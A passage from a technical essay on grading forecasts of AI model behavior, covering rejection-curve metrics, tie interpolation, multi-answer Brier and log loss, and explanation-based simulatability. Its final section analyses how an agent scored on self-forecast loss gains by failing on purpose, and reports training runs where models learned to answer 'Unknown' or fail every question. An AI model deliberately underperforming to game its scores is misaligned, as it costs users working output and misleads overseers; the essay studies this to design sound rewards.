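They go further and argue that the increase in AUROC in the experiment is a real improvement, since the altered classifier's users can separate its right answers from its wrong ones more cleanly. This is less convincing, because with a cutoff just above the altered images, the original classifier keeps the same images as the altered one and gets the same ones right, so its users lose nothing. Ding and colleagues are right that AUROC alone isn't enough to choose between two systems, but Galil and colleagues are also right that AURC is a poor measure of the predictor, because the target model's accuracy affects it so much.

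The dispute mostly disappears when several predictors forecast the same target model on the same tasks, because accuracy is then the same for all of them. Ding and colleagues prove that if one predictor is at least as good as another at every point of the ROC curve, the same holds for the risk-coverage curve. But when the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can still rank the predictors differently, and Traub and colleagues explain why.

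### Failures with high forecasts

AURC gives a very large weight to failures near the top of the ranking. If the task with the highest forecast fails, the error rate is 100% when only that task remains, 50% when two remain, and so on. In a test of 1,000 tasks with no ties, that failure adds 0.0075 to AURC, more than half of B's score. A failure in the middle of the ranking adds only 0.0007. The same failures add 0.0010 and 0.0005 to AUGRC, respectively.

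Three predictors that each rank ten tasks show what can go wrong. The second column gives the positions of the failed tasks, counting from the highest forecast.

| Predictor | Failures | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Ratio, errors over all tasks | Ratio, accuracy on kept tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1st, 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.61 |
| H | 5th, 6th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.30 |
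| J | 4th, 5th, 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 | −0.14 | 0.18 |

G and H rank equally well by AUROC, but G's AURC is twice as high because it ranks a failure at the top. J has a better AURC than G, even though J's target model is less accurate and J's ranking is worse. The version of the rejection ratio that uses kept tasks has the same problem. It gives J a positive score, although J ranks successes and failures slightly worse than guessing would.

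Traub and colleagues found this pattern on real images too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Four of the first method's 446 mistakes, made with very high confidence, caused large peaks in its risk curve. The images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may magnify labeling errors. Across six image datasets and 13 confidence measures, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three measures on five datasets.

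A heavy penalty for confident failures makes sense if the engineers will merge only the few patches with the highest forecasts, because failures among those patches are the ones that matter. But AURC applies the same weighting even if they plan to keep 90% of the patches.

A simple alternative is to average over only the coverages someone might use. Galil and colleagues suggest this for AURC, and Traub and colleagues for AUGRC. If the engineers might read between 0 and 200 of the patches, the average accuracy of the rest is 97.9% with B, 95% with A and 99.4% with a perfect predictor. Leaving out the lowest coverages also avoids the noisy end of the curve, where only a few tasks remain. Ielanskyi and colleagues mention reports that including rejection rates above 50% distorts the prediction rejection ratio.

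When accuracy is fixed, the formula above implies that a higher AUROC always means a lower AUGRC, so AUGRC can't settle a comparison that AUROC leaves open. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which tests ways to decide when a system should abstain on rare diseases, checked the formula on its own results and found agreement to within 0.00001. It therefore reports AUROC together with results at one operating point, and doesn't count AUGRC as separate evidence. In one of its comparisons, the method that did better over the whole curve did worse at the chosen operating point, though neither difference was conclusive.

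### What language model studies report

Studies of language models use all of these measures and have not agreed on one. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) relies mainly on the prediction rejection ratio, computed on kept answers. *PropUQ-MAS* reports the same version of the ratio with AUROC, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports excess AURC with AUROC. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports AUROC, AUGRC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). Elahi and colleagues use AUARC as their main measure.

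This makes results hard to compare across papers, but a reader can often convert them. A reader who knows the accuracy can use the formula to convert between AUROC and AUGRC. No such formula exists for AUARC, AURC or the ratio computed on kept tasks, because they depend on where in the ranking the failures are.

### Ties and interpolation

Language models tend to output a few round numbers as confidence levels, so many of their rejection curves have only a few points. The grader has to decide how to connect these points, and that decision can change the result more than the choice of summary does.

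B's accuracy-rejection curve has two points from the data: 95% accuracy with no tasks rejected and 98.9% with 100 rejected. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when all tasks are rejected. Graders commonly fill the gaps between these points in one of three ways. They can break ties at random, as above. They can use stepwise interpolation, which keeps accuracy at its last value until the next whole group of tied tasks has been rejected. Or they can use linear interpolation, which connects the points with straight lines.

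| | A's AUARC | B's AUARC |
|---|---|---|
| Ties broken at random | 0.950 | 0.987 |
| Stepwise | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Linear | 0.975 | 0.992 |

The straight line inflates A's score because of its ties. A's only point from the data is 95% accuracy with nothing rejected, and the line rises from that point to the 100% assigned by convention when everything is rejected. Halfway along, the line gives an accuracy of 97.5%, but rejecting half the tasks would leave accuracy at 95%. For a target model with 60% accuracy, linear interpolation would raise a constant forecast's AUARC from 0.60 to 0.80.

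In work at Amazon published in 2026, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, showed how much this matters in practice. They had the model Qwen3-32B label texts from four datasets and compared five ways to get its confidence in each label:

| Method | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of four sampled answers that agree (consistency sampling) | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
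| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of several stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Probability of the label's token | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Consistency sampling falls from first place to last. With four samples it can take only a few values, so it has many ties. The token probability has almost no ties, and its score doesn't change. Consistency sampling also has the lowest AUROC, at 0.57.

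Random confidence scores had a stepwise AUARC of 0.652, which should be close to the model's average accuracy. With linear interpolation, a constant forecast would therefore have scored about 0.83, higher than any of the five methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues checked the public code of several earlier studies and found that researchers often compute AUARC with linear interpolation.

They recommend stepwise interpolation, which is right if users can only set a cutoff and must treat all tied tasks alike. Breaking ties at random suits users who can reject part of a tied group, such as engineers who have time to read only 50 of B's 100 flagged patches. Both methods score a constant forecast correctly.

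Straight lines are correct for AUGRC because the expected number of failures left falls in a straight line when the grader removes tied tasks in random order. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) averages over all possible orders of tied tasks. According to the paper, a cruder sum that uses only the value at the end of each step adds the failure rate divided by twice the number of tasks. This is 0.000025 for the test of 1,000 tasks, but 0.002 for 100 tasks with a 40% failure rate, which can be enough to change a close comparison.

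Ties also limit which rejection rates a user can choose. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence took only eight different values and was exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting 23.6% of the reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, a user would have had to move to the next confidence level and reject 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced this problem by using the probabilities the model gave to every possible digit of its stated confidence, not just the digits it wrote. Averaging over the digits with these probabilities gave 630 different scores on SST-2, so users could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews. Across the four datasets, the new scores had a stepwise AUARC of 0.736, slightly higher than that of any of the five original methods, and took a quarter as much computation as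 averaging several stated confidences.

### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues built their benchmark, PredictaBoard, around rejection curves. Each entry pairs a target model with a predictor. They score the two together because ranking pairs by the predictor's accuracy alone would favor a target model that always fails and is therefore perfectly predictable. The rejection curve for such a model never rises above zero.

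Scoring pairs also means that a pair with a weaker target model can score better if that model's failures are easier to predict. In one illustration, the first system is right 66% of the time and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132, while the second is right only 50% of the time but its predictor has a Brier score of 0.029. The second pair can keep more tasks at error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

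Their main measure is coverage at error tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and they also report AUARC. Predictors can't use the target model's answer. This keeps a persuasive wrong answer from misleading them and avoids running the target model on tasks it will probably fail. Predictors may use the target model's internal activations while it reads the question, but in the first experiments they used only the question's text.

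Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 target models on MMLU-Pro and trained 12 predictors for each, combining four ways of turning the question into numbers with three standard classifiers. Most of these 492 predictors did about as well as guessing or a constant forecast, and only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7. Small language models trained as predictors did worse than the simple classifiers.

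The most accurate target model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, answered 75% of the questions correctly. The best pairs had good coverage at a tolerance of 20%, but their coverage dropped sharply at 10% and 5%. Below 5%, coverage was close to zero for every predictor.

An AUROC of 0.7 is too low to prevent such a drop. Suppose a target model is right 75% of the time, and the forecasts for its successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width that overlap enough to give an AUROC of 0.7. Coverage would then be about 82% at a tolerance of 20%, 24% at 10% and 3% at 5%. Rejecting about 18% of the questions cuts the error rate from 25% to 20%, but to reach 5%, the predictor has to find a group of questions on which the model rarely fails.

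The ranking of the pairs by coverage also changed with the tolerance. In one comparison, the first pair had higher coverage at a 20% tolerance, but the second had higher coverage at 10%. The curve for GPT-4o varied substantially between predictors.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested the predictors trained on MMLU-Pro on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 other kinds of reasoning problems. Coverage was lower. Different pairs ranked highest, so a pair's rank on familiar questions was a poor guide to its rank on new ones.

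PredictaBoard scores can't show by themselves whether a predictor is good, because a more accurate target model raises coverage even if the predictor stays the same. All the best pairs included a target model from the top quarter for accuracy. With a target model that succeeds 95% of the time, a constant forecast would get full coverage at all three tolerances. Comparing predictors therefore requires pairs with the same target model, and newer target models will need stricter tolerances than 5%.

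## Grading forecasts of what the model will answer

Sometimes a user needs to know which answer the target model will give, whether or not it is right. Suppose the engineers ask the coding agent to add login sessions to a product. The agent could store the sessions in a database (Redis, PostgreSQL or SQLite) or in plain files, and all four options would work. The engineers have to prepare the servers in advance, so they want a probability for each option.

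### Brier score and log loss for several answers

The predictor gives each possible answer $k$ a probability $p_k$, and these add up to 1. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the answer the target model gives and 0 for the others. Then

$$\text{Brier loss}=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2\qquad\qquad \text{log loss}=-\ln(\text{probability given to the actual answer})$$

This is the original version of Brier's score, which ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows the loss that two new predictors, K and L, would have for each choice the agent might make.

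| The agent's choice | K's forecast | L's forecast | K's Brier loss | L's Brier loss | K's log loss | L's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| PostgreSQL | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| SQLite | 0 | 0.10 | 1.52 | 1.22 | infinite | 2.30 |
| Plain files | 0 | 0.10 | 1.52 | 1.22 | infinite | 2.30 |

If the agent chooses Redis, K and L have the same log loss because both gave Redis 0.60. K's Brier loss is higher because K put all its remaining probability on one wrong option. The locality of log loss therefore matters when there are more than two possible answers, although both rules are still strictly proper.

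If the target model gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$, each answer contributes $(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$ to the expected Brier loss, by the same identity as for success and failure. The sum is

$$\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2+1-\sum_k q_k^2$$

The part after the first sum is the noise floor. It is also the score of a constant forecast that matches how often the target model gives each answer across a test. If the target model chooses the four options 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the time, the constant forecast scores 0.64. If it chooses them 95%, 3%, 1% and 1% of the time, the forecast scores 0.10. A target model that keeps giving the same answer therefore makes its predictors look more skilled than they are, as does one that nearly always succeeds.

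### Grouping open-ended answers

For an open-ended question, the grader also needs a rule for which wordings count as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) calls this rule a collapsing function because it maps every text the model might write to one of a limited number of classes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a language model a written rule of this kind. The rule groups "Mount Everest" with "Everest". It also ignores expressions of doubt, so it groups "Jupiter" with "I think it's Jupiter".

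The rule for deciding which answers count as the same can affect the score more than the quality of the forecast does. Suppose the target model, asked for the highest mountain, answers "Everest" 50% of the time, "Mount Everest" 40% and "K2" 10%. A predictor gives 0.9 to "Mount Everest" and 0.1 to "K2". If the grader groups the two names for Everest, the forecast matches the model's probabilities exactly and its expected Brier loss is 0.18. If the grader keeps them separate, the expected loss is 1.08, which is worse than the loss from giving each of the three wordings a probability of one third.

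Merging groups never increases log loss, because the merged group has at least as much probability as each group that went into it. Merging can increase Brier loss when the actual answer is outside the merged group. A grader who puts every answer in one group gives every predictor a perfect score under both rules. Scores are therefore comparable only when all the forecasts, including the reference forecast, are graded with the same grouping.

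*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) converts a language model's forecasts of two players' moves in rock-paper-scissors into forecasts of a win, a draw or a loss, and computes the Brier score on those three results. Grouping the moves by result can hide errors. If the model forecasts rock against scissors with certainty and the players play paper against rock, the Brier loss is zero because the first player wins either way, even though both forecast moves were wrong. The study also measures error on the moves themselves, which would expose these mistakes.

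In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) ran a model repeatedly on tasks such as classifying borrowers and grouped its answers by hand. They treat this grouping as part of the measurement, and recommend validating it and checking how sensitive the results are to it.

Some grading methods give partial credit instead of sorting answers into groups. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict other models' short answers to questions about a passage, with and without an explanation from the model being predicted. They scored the same predictions by exact match and by word overlap. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning of Mistral-7B-Instruct improved predictions of its answers by 18.4 points on exact match and 22.4 on word overlap. For explanations that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct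 wrote after answering, the gain was larger on exact match, at 4.5 points compared with 3.2 on word overlap.

### Turning behavior into yes-or-no questions

A grader can avoid grouping by asking about one checkable feature of the answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features such as the second character of an answer, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. A short program can check most of these, and the grader can then use the ordinary scores for two outcomes. However, a predictor may get the feature right without being able to predict the rest of the answer.

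*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to behavior with no obvious list of answers. A predictor sees the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and gives the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurs. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

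The researchers label a claim true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of up to 13 points, so the gap protects most labels from sampling noise. Discarding the borderline cases also makes the test easier than forecasting the effect of an arbitrary edit. The researchers take at most two true and two false claims from each investigation so that no one answer dominates. The baseline is a predictor that sees only the conversation. Giving it any of three tools for reading the target model's internal activations did not improve its accuracy or AUROC.

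### Scoring a predictor from two guesses

Some predictors can produce guesses but no probabilities. For example, a language model that imitates the target model writes one answer per run, and nobody can list the probabilities of all the answers it might write. Two independent guesses from such a predictor are still enough for an unbiased estimate of its Brier score.

To see why, expand the square. If the target model's answer is $y$ and the predictor would guess answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

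$$\text{Brier loss}=1-2p(y)+\sum_x p(x)^2$$

The probability that a guess matches the actual answer is $p(y)$. The probability that two independent guesses match each other is $\sum_x p(x)^2$, because both are $x$ with probability $p(x)^2$. Let $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ be 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For guesses $x_1$ and $x_2$, the estimate

$$1-\mathbb 1\{x_1=y\}-\mathbb 1\{x_2=y\}+\mathbb 1\{x_1=x_2\}$$

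therefore equals the Brier loss on average. It can take only three values.

| The two guesses | Estimated Brier loss |
|---|---|
| At least one is right | 0 |
| Both are wrong and they differ | 1 |
| Both are wrong and they agree | 2 |

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, use this estimate for a language model that predicts several tokens at once as a list of numbers, so it gives no explicit probabilities for the text. They write the score as a reward, so the loss above is 1 minus their score. To check the method, they applied it to ordinary language models, whose log loss is easy to compute. Across models and stages of training, a combined score for sequences of one to four tokens had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss. They study text prediction, but the same algebra applies to forecasts of another model's answers.

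The two guesses must be independent. Suppose the agent chooses Redis half the time and PostgreSQL the other half. A predictor that correctly gives each option a probability of one half, and draws each guess separately from those probabilities, has an expected loss of 0.50. If it makes both guesses together, it can guess one of each and get a perfect loss of zero every time. The grader should therefore run the predictor twice, with no memory of the first run.

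Scoring single guesses by how often they match is simpler but improper. Shao and colleagues point this out for an equivalent rule, which rewards the probability the predictor gave to the actual answer. If the agent chooses Redis 60% of the time and PostgreSQL 40%, a predictor that samples from those probabilities matches 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but one that always guesses Redis matches 60% of the time. The estimate from two guesses correctly ranks the sampling predictor higher, with an expected loss of 0.48 compared with 0.80 for always guessing Redis.

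An estimate for one question is very noisy. When the agent chooses Redis, K's true Brier loss is 0.32, but its estimated loss is 2 with probability 0.16 and otherwise 0. The standard error of an average over 1,000 such questions is about 0.02. More guesses help. If $c_x$ of $n$ guesses are $x$, averaging over all pairs gives

$$1-\frac{2c_y}{n}+\sum_x\frac{c_x(c_x-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Treating the shares $c_x/n$ as the predictor's probabilities adds $(1-\sum_x p(x)^2)/n$ to the expected loss, which penalizes predictors for spreading probability across answers. With ten guesses, the honest predictor's loss rises from 0.48 to 0.53, while the loss of the predictor that always guesses Redis stays at 0.80.

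Log loss has no unbiased estimate of this kind. If an answer appears in none of the guesses, its share is zero and its log loss is infinite, and any fix for this depends on a number the grader chooses.

Counting answers from the target model can cause a different bias. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show that using the same sample to find the most common answer and measure its share overestimates that share on average. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more common one in a sample of ten has an average share of 62%. They suggest finding the most common answer in one batch and measuring its share in another, which would give 50% on average here.

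### Baselines for match rates

Match rates have the same weakness as hit rates, because a predictor can score well by always guessing the target model's usual answer. Binder and colleagues therefore compare every predictor with a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question, and they count a predictor as failing if it doesn't beat this baseline. For example, if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" gives a match rate of 80%. Before special training, the models they tested did about as well as the baseline.

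Always predicting the most common answer is the easiest baseline to beat. A predictor can also repeat the target model's answer to a closely related question or, if the model has answered the same question before, use the shares of its past answers. All three baselines can have a high match rate without any information about why the model answers as it does.

Other models' answers are another useful baseline, since many models behave alike. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models on nine behavioral tests. One test recorded, for each school subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The other models' average rates had a mean correlation of 0.53 with the target model's rates. When the target model saw the exact questions and forecast its own rates, the correlation was only 0.24. The baseline's correlation ranged from 0.89 for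 cheating on tasks to −0.09 for one of two tests of whether agents follow policies. Correlation gives no credit to a constant forecast, but like AUROC, it doesn't penalize forecasts for all being too high or too low.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) forecasts each of 105 models' answers from how often the other models gave the same answers, and scores the forecasts by log loss in bits. The hardest model to predict was phi-4, at 5.30 bits, compared with 2.13 for Llama-3.3-70B. These losses correspond to typical forecast probabilities of 2.5% and 23% for the answers the models gave. Of phi-4's answers, 32% matched no other model's. Such answers would have infinite loss if the study didn't add one imaginary count to every answer, and this choice largely determines their loss.

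### Does an explanation help?

Researchers also use forecasts of answers to grade explanations. An accurate explanation of one answer should help a predictor forecast the model's answer to a similar question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 18 target models and 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them drawn from tables of data on people. One question might describe a patient and ask whether the patient has heart disease, and the other would describe a patient who differs in one or two details.

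The predictor, another language model, sees the first question, the target model's answer to it and the second question. It then predicts the second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in match rate is the simulatability gain. The researchers divide it by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized simulatability gain}=\frac{\text{match rate with}-\text{match rate without}}{1-\text{match rate without}}$$

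This is a skill score for match rates that uses the same predictor's guesses without the explanation as the reference. Averaged over five predictors, the score ranged from 11% to 37%.

| Target model | Match rate without explanation | Match rate with explanation | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
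| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |

With explanations, the predictors did about equally well on Gemma 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemma has the higher normalized gain because it was harder to predict without explanations. Normalized gain therefore measures how much the explanations add, and a user who wants the more predictable model should compare match rates.

Mayne and colleagues warn that the normalized gain becomes noisy when the match rate without explanations is already high. Suppose a predictor makes 300 mistakes on 1,000 pairs, and explanations correct 150 of them but cause 50 new ones. The normalized gain is 33%, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the predictor makes only 30 mistakes, and explanations correct 15 and cause 5, the gain is still 33%, but the standard error is about 12 points.

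The normalized gain also depends on the predictor. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) likewise found that explanations on yes-or-no questions helped a weaker predictor about twice as much as a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

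A harder test would compare the predictor with a rule that always predicts the target model will repeat its first answer. On pairs where the target model didn't change its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. The rule is right on all of those pairs and wrong on the rest. If a target model kept its answer on 80% of pairs, an explanation that raised a predictor's match rate from 70% to 80% would only make the predictor as accurate as the rule. Mayne and colleagues chose pairs with a mixture of correct answers, which should make changes more common and the rule less accurate, but reporting the rule's match rate would still be useful.

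For the Qwen 3 models, they also used an alternative baseline: predictions made from the second question alone. Qwen 3 0.6B had gained least from explanations in the main test, but against this baseline it had the largest gain of its family. It nearly always chose the same one of the two possible answers, so a predictor could learn most of what it needed from the first answer.

Even a perfect explanation can't make a random answer predictable. The researchers sampled many answers from two of the target models to calculate the normalized gain of a predictor that always guesses the model's most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with measured gains of about 35% for both. Most of the remaining errors therefore had causes other than randomness. Some came from the explanations, about 6% to 15% of which, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the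 wrong answer.

### Brand mentions and the choice of reference

*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (October 2026, expanded in November) tests how well a model's past answers predict its next ones. Its author, Dmitrij Żatuchin, founded Rankfor.AI, which funded the work and sells measurements of brands' visibility in AI answers. In each wave, the target model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 54 questions from imaginary buyers of business software three times each. The forecasts gave the probability that it would name each of four brands, and Żatuchin froze them before collecting each wave of answers.

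The best predictor was very simple. For each question and brand, it took the share of earlier answers to the same question that named the brand, raising shares below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowering shares above 0.95 to 0.95. For answers given eight hours after the last of those, its Brier score was 0.026 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Its skill depends heavily on which reference forecast it is compared with.

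| Reference forecast | Reference's Brier score | Skill of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.250 | 0.90 |
| Overall rate: how often the model names any of the brands | 0.235 | 0.89 |
| Brand history: how often it names this brand, over all questions | 0.105 | 0.75 |
| Three past answers to the same question, pulled toward the brand's rate | 0.059 | 0.56 |

Much of the 0.89 comes from which brands the model favors, because brand history alone has a skill of 0.55 compared with the overall rate. The 0.75 measures what the individual question's history adds to brand history. A new predictor meant to capture why Gemini recommends a product would need to beat the question's history, which means a skill above 0.75 compared with brand history.

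The best predictor scored within about 0.004 of the noise floor, the lowest score anyone could expect. In the wave after eight hours, the model's three answers disagreed about a brand in only 14 of 216 combinations of question and brand, which gives a noise floor of about 0.022 under the method for repeated attempts. The limits of 0.05 and 0.95 account for about half of the 0.004 difference, since the model named most brands either always or never.

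The same forecasts scored 0.027 after 30 days and 0.033 after 52. They were much less accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another model from the same company, with a score of 0.079 and a skill of 0.36 compared with brand history. An earlier experiment tried to forecast mentions of brands with no past answers. Its main model scored 0.49, about twice the loss from always forecasting 0.5.

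## Scoring a model that forecasts itself or is trained on its score

A strictly proper rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work shares it. The assumption is safe if predictor B forecasts the results of a coding agent that never sees B's forecasts. It can fail if the agent forecasts its own success, because it controls both the forecast and the work.

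### When predictable failure scores best

Suppose a coding agent forecasts its own success on a task and is scored only on the forecast's Brier loss. If it tries, it succeeds 95% of the time, but it can also fail on purpose by submitting an empty patch. Trying and forecasting 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Submitting an empty patch and forecasting 0 has a loss of 0.

Both forecasts are honest, so the rule is still proper. But a proper rule only makes the honest forecast best for a given chance of success $p$, and here the agent also chooses $p$. The expected loss of an honest forecast, $p(1-p)$, is zero when either success or failure is certain, and certain failure is much easier to arrange. Log loss has the same problem, since its expected value is 0.199 if the agent tries and 0 if it submits the empty patch.

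The other measures of forecast quality don't reveal the problem either. Suppose the agent knows as much as B about the 1,000 tasks. It submits empty patches for the 100 flagged tasks, forecasts 0 for each, and works normally on the rest.

| | Tries every task | Fails the flagged tasks on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0339 | 0.0099 |
| Brier skill score | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.95 |
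| Success rate | 95% | 89% |

All three measures of the forecasts improve, while the engineers lose 60 good patches.

### Adding a reward for success

A simple fix is to give the agent one point for success and subtract the Brier loss. If its chance of success is $p$ and its forecast is honest, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the agent always gains by improving its chances. Trying at 95% earns 0.90, and the empty patch earns 0.

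With log loss in place of the Brier loss, the expected reward is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For a task with a 30% chance of success, this is 0.300 − 0.611 = −0.311, below the 0 for certain failure. The table also includes a reward that subtracts twice the Brier loss.

| Chance of success | Success minus Brier loss | Success minus twice the Brier loss | Success minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
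| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Failing on purpose gives the agent a higher expected reward when its chance of success is below 50% with the doubled Brier loss, or below about 65% with log loss. This is because both losses penalize a success forecast at 0 by more than the reward for succeeding. With the ordinary Brier loss, the total reward for such a success is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a failure. With the doubled loss it is 1 − 2 = −1, and with log loss the penalty is infinite, so an agent that expects to fail has a reason to make sure it fails.

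Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove a general condition. Let $S(s,1)$ and $S(s,0)$ be a proper rule's losses for forecast $s$ after a success and a failure, and let $\lambda$ be the reward for success. An honest forecaster's expected reward is

$$W(p)=\lambda p-pS(p,1)-(1-p)S(p,0)$$

and its slope is

$$W'(p)=\lambda-[S(p,1)-S(p,0)]$$

The slope has no terms for the change in the forecast. They cancel because an honest forecast already minimizes the expected loss. The reward therefore never falls as $p$ rises if and only if $S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda$ for every $p$. (A misprint in the paper's appendix drops $\lambda$ from the final line for the slope and reverses the sign, but the condition it states is correct.)

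For the Brier loss, the difference is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$, which is at most 1, so a reward of one point is just enough. For log loss, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough unless the grader limits the forecasts. If forecasts must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the difference is at most $\ln 99$, and a success reward of 4.6 is enough.

The paper's abstract says that the result holds for any bounded proper rule. That is true only if the reward for success is large enough for the rule. Twice the Brier loss, for example, is bounded, but the result fails for it when the reward is one point. Boundedness isn't necessary either, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. One of their rules rewards a success with $s$ and a failure with $s+\ln(1-s)$.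 The penalty for a confident failure is unbounded, yet the expected reward for an honest forecast, $p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, always rises with $p$. For a proper rule, the result depends on whether a success earns at least as much as a failure when the forecast is near 0.

### Training on correctness and confidence together

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more common. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and its confidence in the answer. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics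 problems. The comparison models earned a reward only for correct answers.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
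| | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy barely changed on the kinds of question used in training, but calibration improved a lot. The improvement came mainly from the reward. Telling the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The Brier score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.235 that a constant forecast of 62.1% would score, which gives a skill score of about 0.1. Most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence.

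### What later studies found

Tan and colleagues showed that models learn to fail when the reward favors failure. They trained three small models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63% | 42% | 20% |
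| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier loss or log loss alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled Brier loss, the model often answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Another model, Gemma 4 E2B, got every question wrong after training on log loss alone. It still predicted its own performance almost perfectly by two measures, with a Brier score of 0.0000 and an ECE of 0.005.

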